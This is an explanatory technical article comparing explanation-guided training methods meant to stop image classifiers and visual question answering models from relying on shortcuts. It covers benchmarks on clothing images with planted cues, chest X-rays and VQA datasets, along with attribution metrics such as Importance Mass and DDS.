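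Every version has 20,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and two test sets of 5,000 images each. In the ordinary test set, the cue matches the garment as often as in training. In the shifted test set, $p$ is 0.1, so the cue does not help predict the class.

Because $p$ never reaches 1, these shortcuts are easier to unlearn than the coloured patches in the ISIC archive, which never appear beside a malignant lesion. At $p = 0.95$, about 1,000 training images carry a cue that contradicts the garment. A network that followed only the cue would misclassify them, so the ordinary classification loss already favours learning the garment to some extent.

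Dembinsky and colleagues used a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet. They tried each addition to the loss at five strengths, with five random seeds per strength, and trained ten unguided networks as the baseline. The seed sets the random elements of training, so using several shows how much the results vary by chance. This makes 110 networks per architecture for each version of the images, not counting any that combined additions.

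### Two objectives that change the image and two that act on the attribution

The training loss is cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times one of four terms, which the researchers call objectives. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined the same four to train networks that answer questions about pictures.

*Sufficiency* trains the network to name the garment when the rest of the image is gone. With $m$ as the mask and $\mu$ as the mean background of the dataset, the altered image and the loss are

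$$x_e = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \mu, \qquad L_{\text{Suff}} = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(f(x_e),\, y\big).$$

*Uncertainty* does the opposite. It covers the garment and trains the network to give all ten classes the same probability:

$$L_{\text{Unc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_u),\, \text{Uniform}\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A circle covers the garment in $x_u$ because a shirt-shaped hole would still reveal the class.

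The other two objectives leave the image alone and use the input gradient for the correct class. Dembinsky and colleagues take absolute values, add them up over the colour channels and normalise the result into a map $\xi$. *Invariance* penalises the part of the map that lies on marked features, and is the explanation penalty in this comparison:

$$L_{\text{Inv}} = \sum_i m_i\, \xi_i .$$

*Alignment* also rewards a map for having the garment's shape:

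$$L_{\text{Align}} = 1 - \cos(\xi,\, 1-m).$$

Suppose a garment has 100 pixels and all of the attribution is on one of them. The Invariance loss is zero because no attribution lies outside the garment. The cosine is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so the Alignment loss is 0.9. The Alignment loss reaches zero only if the attribution covers the garment evenly.

Unlike the 2017 loss, Invariance penalises a share of the attribution instead of its absolute size. If the gradients add up to 3 on the patch and 1 on the garment, the patch has 75% of the attribution. Raising the garment's total to 9 cuts that share to 25% without changing the patch's gradient. This would still be an improvement in a linear network, because the garment would then tend to outweigh the patch. But the share can be misleading in a nonlinear network. In the two-input model $0.5c + \tanh(5s)$, the shortcut $s$ has 0.2% of the attribution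 at the training points and still determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree.

Dembinsky and colleagues also trained networks with all four objectives together, each at the strength that had worked best alone.

### Four measurements

The simplest measurement is accuracy on the shifted test set. Dembinsky and colleagues measure reliance more directly by testing each network on two kinds of stripped-down image. Foreground-only images show the garment on the mean background. Shortcut-only images show just the patch, the tint or the photograph, and this cue always indicates the class, so a network could score 100% by following it. The foreground-only accuracy minus the shortcut-only accuracy measures which evidence the network handles better. The researchers also report the two accuracies separately, because the difference can rise even when both fall.

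*Importance Mass* measures plausibility. It is the fraction of the absolute attribution that lies on the garment:

$$\mathrm{IM} = \frac{\sum_i (1-m_i)\,|\xi_i|}{\sum_i |\xi_i|}.$$

A map that spread importance evenly over the image would have an Importance Mass equal to the garment's share of the image area. If the normalisation makes a gradient map add up to 1, its Importance Mass on a correctly classified image is $1 - L_{\text{Inv}}$. A higher score for that map therefore shows only that the network's success on the training objective extends to new images.

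They computed the score for six attribution methods. Three use gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The other three, occlusion, LIME and SHAP, measure how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden. SHAP estimates each region's average contribution across many combinations of visible and hidden regions.

Fidelity is harder to score. The *Decaying Degradation Score* (DDS) tests whether a map ranks pixels in the order in which they matter to the network. Starting from the highest-ranked pixels, the test replaces 5% of the image at a time with the mean value and records whether the network still predicts its original class. It then repeats the process starting from the lowest-ranked pixels. Let $M_i$ and $L_i$ be 1 if the original prediction survives step $i$ of the first and second run, respectively, and 0 if it does not. Then

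$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of steps.

DFKI, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, explains in a catalogue of such metrics why both runs are useful. Removing the most relevant pixels first tests whether the network needed them, while removing the least relevant first tests whether the remaining pixels are enough. The cubic factor gives early steps more weight, so with 20 steps, the first five account for two-thirds of the total weight.

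Subtracting one run from the other also gives some protection against unfamiliar fill colours. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes time-series classifiers whose probability for the predicted class dropped from 1 to 0 after a minimal change, however relevant the altered features were. A score that only removed the most relevant features would count this drop as success. In the DDS, the probability drops in both runs, so their difference stays near zero.

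The protection is incomplete, because a score near zero can result from either a poor map or an unsuitable fill. For images, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing ways of altering pixels often failed to separate valid attribution methods from random maps. Šimić and colleagues recommend using several kinds of alteration. Dembinsky and colleagues used two, mean replacement and Gaussian noise, and reached similar conclusions with both.

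A high DDS also doesn't mean a network uses the right evidence. If the network relies on the patch and the map highlights the patch, the map should score high.

### Changes in accuracy and reliance

Without guidance, ResNet18 scored higher on patch-only images than on garment-only images at every correlation, even at $p = 0.5$, where the patch contradicts the garment half the time. With backgrounds and colour casts, it mostly used the garment at the lowest correlation and relied more on the shortcut as the correlation rose. On clean images it relied on the garment, so the unfamiliar plain background in the foreground-only test cannot by itself explain the preference for patches.

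Sufficiency, which alters the training images, raised accuracy on the shifted test set by an average of up to 4.8 percentage points. The largest average gain for Invariance and Alignment was 1.6 points. Sufficiency also shifted models' reliance from the shortcut to the garment most reliably. This shift was clearest for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, where foreground-only accuracy rose and the shortcut became less dominant.

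Uncertainty also changes the image, but it was much less successful. It sometimes reduced accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often reduced accuracy on the garment alone too. A network can satisfy this objective by making uncertain predictions for every image without a garment, and nothing in the term makes it better at recognising garments. Changing the input therefore does not fully explain Sufficiency's success. Its altered images also come with correct labels, which show the network that the garment alone determines the class.

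All four objectives had trouble with the colour cast. Hiding the background does not cleanly remove a tint that covers the whole image, and a model whose map is concentrated on the garment could still read the tint from the garment's pixels. Rieger and colleagues similarly failed to correct a network that had learned the colours of digits.

Invariance and Alignment made networks favour the garment in some settings, but less often than Sufficiency and usually by a smaller margin. The combined objective sometimes moved networks strongly towards the garment when the shortcut was a patch or background, often by greatly reducing accuracy on the shortcut alone. These changes did not always bring the largest gains on the shifted test set.

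### Which maps became more plausible

The order was nearly reversed for plausibility. Objectives that act on the attribution raised Importance Mass by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency raised it less and Uncertainty did not raise it consistently.

These gains carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which changed in much the same way as the plain gradient, as expected, since both average gradients. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps improved less, and less consistently. An occlusion map is a set of small ablation tests, here on squares of 12 by 12 pixels. If Invariance had largely ended a network's reliance on the patch, covering the patch should have had much less effect, and the occlusion map should have changed too. The weaker gains in these maps therefore fit the weaker gains in accuracy, but they are not conclusive, because Friedrich and colleagues found that LIME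 still highlighted the decoy squares after accuracy had fully recovered.

Training moved attribution onto the garment more reliably than it spread attribution over the garment's shape, so the maps did not become neat outlines of the garments. A stricter score, which measures the overlap between the map and the garment at 101 thresholds, improved less than Importance Mass.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found a stronger version of this pattern in text. They trained film-review classifiers so that attention in the top layer matched the words people had marked as relevant. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. Agreement between attention and the marked words rose from 35.6 to 78.6, on a scale where 50 is chance. Agreement barely changed for DecompX, a method that follows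 information through all layers, going from 58.5 to 58.4. For ALTI, another such method, it rose from 59.0 to 64.5.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network satisfied the objective in its top layer without changing which words it used. The same training still improved the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 91.0 to 93.1 on a different collection of film reviews. Better results on new data therefore do not prove that a network has started relying on the marked evidence. Part of the 1.6-point gain in the image benchmark could also come from some other effect of the added loss.

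The other maps changed when the explanation loss was forced very low for an attribution that covers every layer. With attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, ALTI's agreement with the marked words rose to 87.9, but the extra constraint lowered the F1 score on ordinary validation data from 93.0 to 90.8. An explanation loss that covers the whole network seems harder to satisfy superficially.

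### The corner patch at a correlation of 0.95

Fidelity did not track accuracy or plausibility. Invariance and Alignment raised the DDS in some settings, mainly for ResNet18's gradient maps, while Sufficiency often lowered it for ResNet18. The transformer's DDS improved more often, but it started from lower scores. Neither the type of shortcut nor its correlation with the label predicted whether the DDS would rise or fall.

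The most instructive case is ResNet18 with the corner patch at $p = 0.95$, trained with all four objectives together. Accuracy on the shifted test set rose, and the network became better at classifying garments without a patch and worse at guessing the class from a patch alone. Its maps also put substantially more attribution on the garment. By all three measurements the training had worked, but the DDS fell across the explanation methods.

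Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance changed the maps more than the network's behaviour. Before guidance, the network relied on the patch and the maps highlighted it, so the maps scored high on fidelity even though the strategy was bad. Afterwards, the maps highlighted mainly the garment, but the network still responded partly to the patch. Removing the highlighted pixels first would then leave the patch in place, and the original prediction would survive longer than the map implies.

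This interpretation fits the gradient maps, because training optimised them directly. It is less convincing for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which the objectives did not optimise and which depend on the network's response to missing pixels. Sufficiency does not use attributions, yet on backgrounds with $p = 0.95$ it improved accuracy and reliance while the DDS fell for all six methods. The networks' response to missing pixels must also have changed.

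The trained network may be able to use either the garment or the patch. Suppose the patch fits within one 5% step and the garment fills four. If a network uses only the patch, a perfect ranking removes the patch in the first step of one run and in the last step of the other, which gives a DDS of 5.51. If either feature alone is enough to support the prediction, both have to be removed before the prediction changes. That takes at least five steps, so no pixel ranking can score above 2.31. The second network depends less on the patch, but even its best possible map scores much lower.

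Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this problem in a related score, the average drop in output as features are removed one by one. In their example of two small functions, each with four features arranged in pairs, the best possible ordering scores 0.6 when either feature of a pair is enough and 0.925 when both are necessary. For two language classifiers on the same data, the average upper limits were 0.3 and 0.8. They recommend rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. Guidance produces a different network from the baseline, so comparing DDS before and after guidance has the same weakness.

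Alternatively, Sufficiency may make networks more tolerant of missing pixels. It trains them on images filled with the mean background, and the main version of the DDS also replaces pixels with the mean. A network trained with this fill may keep its prediction for longer even as its most important pixels disappear.

There is some evidence against each alternative. Dembinsky and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in their explanation results on the shifted test set, where the patch and the garment usually indicate different classes and so cannot both support the prediction. They also reached similar conclusions with Gaussian noise, which does not resemble the mean fill. The fall in DDS is therefore a good reason to distrust the new maps, but it does not measure how much the network still relies on the patch. Accuracy on patch-only images is better evidence of that.

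### How the design could bias the comparison

Several choices in the benchmark affect how much weight its main comparison can bear, and they do not all favour the same side.

Dembinsky and colleagues report results for the $\lambda$ with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, although their appendix says that they tuned $\lambda$ on the validation set. If they chose it by shifted accuracy, each objective had its best chance to improve behaviour, so the small gains from Invariance and Alignment suggest more strongly that these objectives do little to change it. A developer without shifted data could not choose $\lambda$ this way and might do worse. Choosing by accuracy also understates how plausible the maps could become. When the researchers chose $\lambda$ by plausibility instead, the gains were more consistent, and Invariance and Alignment still performed best.

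Picking the best of five strengths on the test data also inflates the gains. Suppose that no strength had any effect, and that accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averages over five seeds would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the best of five such averages would overstate accuracy by about 1 point on average. This could account for much of a 1.6-point gain but only a small part of a 4.8-point gain.

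The weight given to the penalty may also have held the attribution objectives back. Ross and colleagues' rule for balancing the two loss terms allows an error of about a factor of ten. In the benchmark, the unweighted Invariance loss ranged from about as large as the classification loss to 100 times smaller, especially for the transformer. Since $\lambda$ never exceeded 1, the penalty was sometimes well below the recommended range. Dembinsky and colleagues answer that small values of $\lambda$ already changed the maps and larger ones had little further effect. This suggests that a stronger penalty would not have improved the maps much, though it might have had more effect on behaviour.

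They also kept the learning rate and other settings the same for all objectives. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the 2017 loss needed separate tuning for each model, and that small changes to the learning rate substantially affected GradMask's performance. Using the same learning rate for every objective favours methods that work over a wide range of settings, even though the rule seems fair.

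The rule for deciding when to stop training also differed. For guided networks, the researchers kept the version with the lowest total loss on validation images, including the added term. Under Sufficiency, that term is itself a classification loss on garments without a background. Under Invariance, it is the attribution outside the garment, so the rule could select a version with less attribution there over one that classifies better.

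The training used plain gradients as its only attribution method, and a network can make these gradients small without giving up the shortcut. Integrated gradients or occlusion scores might have corrected more. The choice follows Ying and colleagues, who found that plain gradients worked best in the combined objective, with 72.55% accuracy against 72.43% for expected gradients. However, Invariance and Alignment each worked better with a different attribution method when used alone. Their inputs were also descriptions of detected objects, not pixels, so the method that worked best for them may not be the best for images of clothing.

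The reliance measurement favours Sufficiency because the foreground-only test uses the same kind of image as its training. A network trained on garments against the mean background should do well on that test even if it still relies on the patch when one is present. The shifted test set avoids this problem because it contains complete images with conflicting cues, and Sufficiency did well there too. Some of Sufficiency's gain may still come from training on partly hidden images in general. In one of the question-answering experiments by Ying and colleagues, hiding random features produced more than half of the improvement on shifted data that hiding the annotated ones did.

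A penalty with an average gain of 1.6 points may still have corrected some of the reliance on shortcuts. The average can combine large improvements in some settings with small ones in many others where there was little to correct. For example, a penalty that added 7.2 points in two of the nine shortcut settings and nothing in the other seven would average 1.6. ResNet18 already relied mostly on the garment when backgrounds or tints were weakly correlated with the label, so no objective could help much there. A network can also become less reliant on a patch without changing many of its predictions, if the patch still outweighs the garment in most conflicts. The results show that gradient-based objectives corrected less than Sufficiency under these conditions, and that the gain in Importance Mass was a poor guide to how much they had corrected.

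The planted shortcuts made the comparison possible, but they also suit Sufficiency unusually well. The masks are nearly exact, and hiding everything outside the garment removes a patch or a background completely without removing anything the network needs. Dembinsky and colleagues call for tests on naturally occurring shortcuts, especially in medical images. In these images, an annotator's outline may be inexact and the tissue around a lesion can help with diagnosis, so hiding everything outside the outline could remove core features along with the shortcut.

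## Evidence from chest X-rays and visual question answering

A chest X-ray contains traces of the hospital where it was taken and the direction the beam passed through the patient. If most of the sick patients in a training set come from one hospital, a classifier can do well by recognising the hospital. This kind of shortcut arises without anyone planting it and isn't confined to a corner of the image. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested explanation penalties against two such shortcuts in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

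The researchers started from the common assumption that a saliency map can reveal whether a classifier will fail on new data. If that is right, training a network to ignore everything outside the relevant anatomy should improve both its saliency maps and its accuracy on shifted data. On the X-rays, the two often did not improve together. All four inventors of GradMask took part in the study, so its mixed results can't be blamed on a rival group's poor implementation.

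### Five ways to use an outline of the anatomy

Two of the methods they compared penalise input gradients on the marked features, here everything outside the relevant region. These are the 2017 "right for the right reasons" loss and the contrast version of GradMask. The other three use an altered copy of each image, in which the marked pixels are shuffled:

$$\tilde x = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \text{shuffle}(x).$$

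Shuffling destroys shapes outside the region without adding unfamiliar colours. It also preserves the overall brightness of the surroundings, so a difference in brightness between two hospitals' images would remain.

The simplest of the three trains an ordinary classifier on the shuffled copies and tests it on intact images. *ActDiff*, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, shows the network both versions and penalises the difference between its internal activations:

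$$L = \sum_x \Big( L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big\| o(\tilde x) - o(x) \big\|_2 \Big),$$

where $o$ stands for the activations of a layer near the end of the network. If the penalty is zero, shuffling the surroundings has no effect on anything the network computes after that layer. ActDiff therefore constrains the response to a large change in the image, unlike a gradient penalty.

The adversarial method has a similar aim. A second network learns to detect from the classifier's activations whether the image was intact or shuffled, and the classifier learns to prevent this while still predicting the label.

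Every classifier was a ResNet-18. After searching for good settings, the researchers trained ten networks per method with different random seeds. To score a map, they selected as many of its highest-ranked pixels as the relevant region contains, then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the region by the number in either. This *overlap* is 1 for a perfect match. The expected overlap of a random map depends on the region's size and is about a third if the region covers half the image, so scores from different tasks are not comparable.

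### Counting crosses

The first task used artificial images with a planted shortcut. The network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In the training images, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The sides were reversed in the validation and test images, so a network that relied on the box would get an AUC of 0. There were 500 training images and 128 each for validation and testing.

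The ordinary network relied on the box. ActDiff and the adversarial method learned to count crosses, although the adversarial method took much longer to converge. The two gradient penalties stopped the networks from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the networks never fully solved the task. All four methods moved attribution away from the box, and across the individual networks, better overlap was associated with better AUC.

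The networks trained on shuffled copies were the exception. They had never been trained on an intact box and counted crosses correctly, but their maps still highlighted the box, so a developer who trusted the maps would have rejected a sound classifier.

### Two X-ray tasks with reversed correlations

For the hospital task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart. The images came from two public collections, PadChest and NIH ChestX-ray, which *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces to a hospital in Spain and the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland. Viviano and colleagues trained on 5,542 images, with 90% of one class drawn from one hospital. They reversed the proportions for validation and testing, which used 2,770 images each. They marked everything outside a circle as irrelevant because earlier networks had used the patient's shoulder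 to recognise the hospital.

In the pneumonia task, the shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. In the training set, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were X-rayed from one direction, while most of those in the validation and test sets were X-rayed from the other. The training set had 2,696 images, and the validation and test sets had 1,348 each. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia, and everything outside the boxes was marked.

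The table gives averages over ten networks, with overlap computed from input gradients.

| Training method | Hospital task, AUC | Hospital task, overlap | Pneumonia task, AUC | Pneumonia task, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
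| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| "Right for the right reasons" | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The correlations substantially hurt the ordinary network's performance. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on enlarged hearts when hospital and disease were unrelated in training, and 0.76 on pneumonia when view and disease were unrelated. An AUC of 0.20 on pneumonia is far worse than guessing, since it means that in 80% of pairs of one healthy and one sick patient, the network rated the healthy patient as more likely to have the disease.

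On the hospital task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both overlap and AUC, which is consistent with the original assumption. But the AUC gains were only 0.03 and 0.04, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.03 to 0.05. The largest AUC gain came from training on shuffled copies, which made the gradient maps slightly worse.

The pneumonia results show more clearly that a model with higher overlap need not have a higher AUC. GradMask had the best gradient overlap, but its AUC was no better than chance. ActDiff had the best AUC, but its overlap was lower than the ordinary network's for all three attribution methods: 0.08 against 0.10 for input gradients, 0.02 against 0.05 for integrated gradients and 0.04 against 0.08 for occlusion.

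GradMask's overlap of 0.17 also equals that of the ordinary network trained without the correlation, which had an AUC of 0.76, so a developer relying on gradient maps would have judged the two equally sound. On occlusion maps, GradMask's overlap was 0.08, the same as for the network misled by the view, while the network trained without the correlation scored 0.11. The penalty had changed the gradient maps it was trained on, but the network's responses to occluded squares were about as badly placed as before. These differences are small, and occlusion with black squares has its own faults, but the pattern matches what Dembinsky and colleagues found with planted shortcuts.

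The model trained with the "right for the right reasons" loss never passed its explanation penalty, so it is not an example of a model that passes while using a shortcut. Its overlap stayed within 0.02 of the ordinary network's on both tasks, probably because the penalty's weight was so small. The search could choose any weight from 0.0001 to 10, and it chose 0.0001 on both shifted tasks. On pneumonia, the learning rate also matched the ordinary network's, so similar AUCs (0.21 and 0.20) were to be expected. Weights from different implementations are not strictly comparable, but 0.0001 is ten million times smaller than the weight Ross and colleagues usually chose, so these experiments hardly tested their loss at full strength.

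### What an AUC of 0.49 can hide

GradMask did have an effect on pneumonia, raising the AUC from 0.20 to 0.49. Suppose that 90% of the sick patients in the test set, and 10% of the healthy ones, have the X-ray view associated with health during training. Among random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, ranking by view alone would be wrong for 81%, right for 1%, and tied for 18%. A network that used only the view would therefore have an AUC of $0.01 + 0.18/2 = 0.10$.

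A network that uses both the view and the disease can score close to 0.50, the AUC of a network that ignores both. If a network ranks 76% of pairs correctly when both patients have the same view, which is what the sound network achieved overall, an AUC of 0.49 implies that it ranks about 58% of pairs wrongly when view and disease conflict. Under the same assumption, the ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 implies that it ranks 93% of these pairs wrongly. GradMask would then have removed a good part of the reliance on the view, though a network that ignored the view would rank only 24% of these pairs wrongly.

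We cannot tell from the published AUCs which of these networks GradMask produced. Computing the AUC separately for each view would show this, because the view cannot raise or lower the AUC when every patient has the same one. If GradMask's networks scored 0.5 within each view, they had stopped detecting pneumonia.

Another reason for caution is that Viviano and colleagues used shifted validation data to tune the methods and decide when to stop training. In an appendix, they repeated the experiments with validation images that had the same correlation as the training images, setting every penalty weight to 1. On pneumonia, the ordinary network and GradMask both scored 0.37 on the reversed test set, and ActDiff scored 0.33. Their validation AUCs were between 0.83 and 0.92, so a developer looking only at those validation images would have seen no sign of the problem. Scores were higher on the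 hospital task, with 0.74 for GradMask, 0.78 for shuffled copies and 0.64 for the ordinary network.

They conclude that a developer needs shifted validation data to find the right weight. But the weight can't fully explain the results, because the ordinary network has no penalty to tune and its AUC still rose from 0.20 to 0.37 when only the validation set changed. ActDiff's AUC halved even though its weight changed only slightly, from 1.6 to 1. When training stops seems to matter a great deal in this task.

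A second appendix gives more reason to doubt that the penalty explains ActDiff's success. The researchers let the search try much smaller penalty weights, and for pneumonia it chose about $9\times10^{-13}$. A weight that small should have no practical influence on training, yet the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suggest that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights because the boxes are small. The learning rate seems a likelier cause, as it was nearly 600 times lower than the ordinary network's. Slow training and shifted validation data may have let the researchers stop training before the network had fully learned to use the view.

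The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ActDiff stops networks from relying on shortcuts. It is still good evidence about saliency maps, because networks with an AUC of 0.68 had maps that looked no better than those of networks with an AUC of 0.20, regardless of why the networks improved.

### Shortcuts outside the marked region

An explanation penalty acts only on marked features, but hospital and view also affect unmarked ones. When Viviano and colleagues separately averaged the images of sick and healthy patients under the view correlation, the two averages differed in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso. A network can therefore recognise the view from pixels inside the boxes, where the penalty is zero by definition.

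This failure differs from the flat gradients of the two-input model because the attribution here could be accurate. A penalty on the shoulders might lead the network to detect the view from the lungs instead, and the map would then correctly highlight the lungs. The map would look more plausible, but the network would rely on the view as much as before. GradMask's results on pneumonia could have come from either mechanism or both.

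A developer also cannot run a clean ablation test on the view, because no simple edit turns a front-to-back X-ray into a back-to-front one. The shifted test set is the only measurement of reliance on the view in this experiment. Developers may have to address the problem through their choice of data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* uses only back-to-front images to compare four hospital collections, because the view is known to cause problems.

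A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so a filter learned inside the region will also respond to similar patterns outside it. Viviano and colleagues offer this as a reason their networks still showed attribution on marked features at test time.

Some X-ray shortcuts have a clear location. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies text stamped in the corner of the image, which can identify the hospital, and traces the network's response to a single component. An annotator could mark such text as easily as a coloured patch. Chest drains are harder to mask. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a tube in the image suggests the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. A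 mask can cover a drain if someone outlines it, but a mask of everything outside the lungs would miss any part of the tube that lies over them.

### Plausible maps at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, asked a related question about single diagnoses, without using an explanation penalty. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH images, then tested them on held-out NIH images and on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions in total, each on whether one patient had one finding.

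They measured plausibility as the share of attribution inside the chest region divided by the region's share of the image, so an evenly spread map scores 1. They then checked whether the findings a network correctly reported as present scored higher than its false alarms.

For DenseNet-121, the plausibility score had an AUC of 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three sites, with an AUC of 0.646 at the NIH and 0.685 in Hanoi. For the transformer, the plausibility score's AUC never exceeded 0.536. Adding the score to an error detector based on confidence raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011 at any site, even at the upper ends of the confidence intervals.

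Using plausibility made the DenseNet-121 detector worse in Hanoi. Among equally confident reports at the NIH, those with more attribution on the chest were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to treat such attribution as a sign of error. In Hanoi, those reports were wrong less often. Chapagai and colleagues think the mix of diseases at each hospital explains much of this reversal, because plausibility did little to predict errors when they looked at one disease at a time.

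They attribute the weak results to the network relying on the chest for false alarms as well as for correct diagnoses. In fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's reports, the map put less weight on the chest than an even spread would. Because nearly every prediction passes this measure, it cannot separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. It could still catch a network that relies on text in the corner of the image, but that kind of error seems to have been rare here.

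This larger study supports Viviano and colleagues only on the narrower point that plausible maps are poor evidence of correct predictions. It can't show whether a penalty would have changed that.

### Random importance maps in visual question answering

The X-ray study leaves open whether the experts' boxes contributed to GradMask's gain on pneumonia. Any additional loss term disturbs training, and a network that learns the training data less thoroughly may also learn the shortcut less thoroughly. Training with boxes in random places would test whether their placement matters. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran a test of this kind on visual question answering (VQA) models, which answer questions about pictures.

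In the visual question answering dataset VQA-CPv2, the shortcut is in the language. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training questions but less common in the test questions. A model that learns to answer "no" without using the image does well in training and badly on the test.

Two existing methods, HINT and SCR, try to cure this by making models attend to the right objects. The model receives the picture as a list of detected regions $v_i$, and both methods compute the sensitivity of an answer $a$ to a region as

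$$S(a, v_i) = \big(\nabla_{v_i} P(a \mid \text{image, question})\big)^{\top}\mathbf 1,$$

the sum of the derivatives of the answer's probability with respect to the numbers that describe the region. HINT penalises the model when these scores rank the regions differently from human attention maps. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region has a higher score than an important one. Both had raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points, and their inventors credited better use of the picture.

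Shrestha and colleagues trained each method separately with human importance scores, inverted scores that favour the irrelevant regions, fixed random scores, and random scores redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Other" questions have answers that are not yes, no or a number.

| Importance scores | HINT, all | SCR, all | HINT, yes/no | SCR, yes/no | HINT, other | SCR, other |
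|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 73.4 | 47.1 | 46.4 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 66.9 | 74.7 | 46.9 | 45.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 67.1 | 74.7 | 46.9 | 45.1 |

Overall accuracy was practically the same whether models were trained with human, inverted or random scores, and these models tended to get the same questions right. Those trained with human scores agreed with the other two kinds on about 90% of the test questions, compared with 84 to 86% for the ordinary model.

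Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss weakened the habit of answering "no", which is enough to do better when most answers are "yes". To test this, they replaced the importance scores with a term that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, right or wrong:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}\big(P, y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(P, \mathbf 0\big),$$

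where BCE is the binary cross-entropy, $P$ the predicted scores for all answers and $y$ the correct ones. The new term involves no picture regions at all. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

They also point to a fall in training accuracy, from 84.0% to between 69.6 and 75.9% for the different versions of HINT and SCR. They argue that a model that used the picture properly would improve on both sets. This is too strict, because a model that gives up a shortcut should lose some accuracy wherever the shortcut still works. Lower training accuracy therefore fits their explanation and the rival one equally well, and the random scores are much better evidence.

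The breakdown by question type complicates their conclusion. On "other" questions, where guessing from the wording helps less, SCR reached 48.0% with human scores and 45.1% with random ones. On yes/no questions, random scores did better by 4.4 points, and the two differences cancelled out in the total. SCR may therefore have learned something about the pictures from the human scores. The benefit over the ordinary model was only 0.8 points, so it can't account for the overall gain of 9 points.

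Like the "right for the right reasons" loss on the X-rays, these methods barely achieved their immediate aim. The rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and the human attention maps was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary model and 0.05 or 0.06 with random scores. Even with human scores, the region with the highest sensitivity was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. The experiment shows that accuracy can improve when attribution has hardly changed, but not what would happen if training had aligned the attributions with the human attention maps.

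*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends such methods on other grounds, arguing that the annotations are often wrong because researchers count any detected region close enough to a relevant object as relevant. In one large dataset, this rule marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning gave 2.6. More than half of the regions that a model learned to favour were therefore irrelevant. If human scores are this noisy, it is less surprising that random scores work equally well.

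### Plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS partly in response to Shrestha's result. VisFIS combines the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested on clothing. Their main dataset, CLEVR-XAI, contains computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and a program records exactly which objects matter for each question. They grouped the questions by opening words and put 80% of each group in either the ordinary data or the shifted test set, and the rest in the other. This gave them 83,000 training questions and 22,000 shifted test questions.

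On the shifted questions, VisFIS raised accuracy from the ordinary model's 36.8% to 43.8%, but with random annotations accuracy fell to 33.3%. On two datasets of real photographs, VisFIS also raised accuracy, by 3.1 and 2.5 points, while random annotations lowered it by 1.9 and 1.3 points. So the content of the annotations mattered. The older methods HINT, SCR and GradMask scored between 37.3% and 38.0% on CLEVR-XAI, no better than a model trained with random objects hidden.

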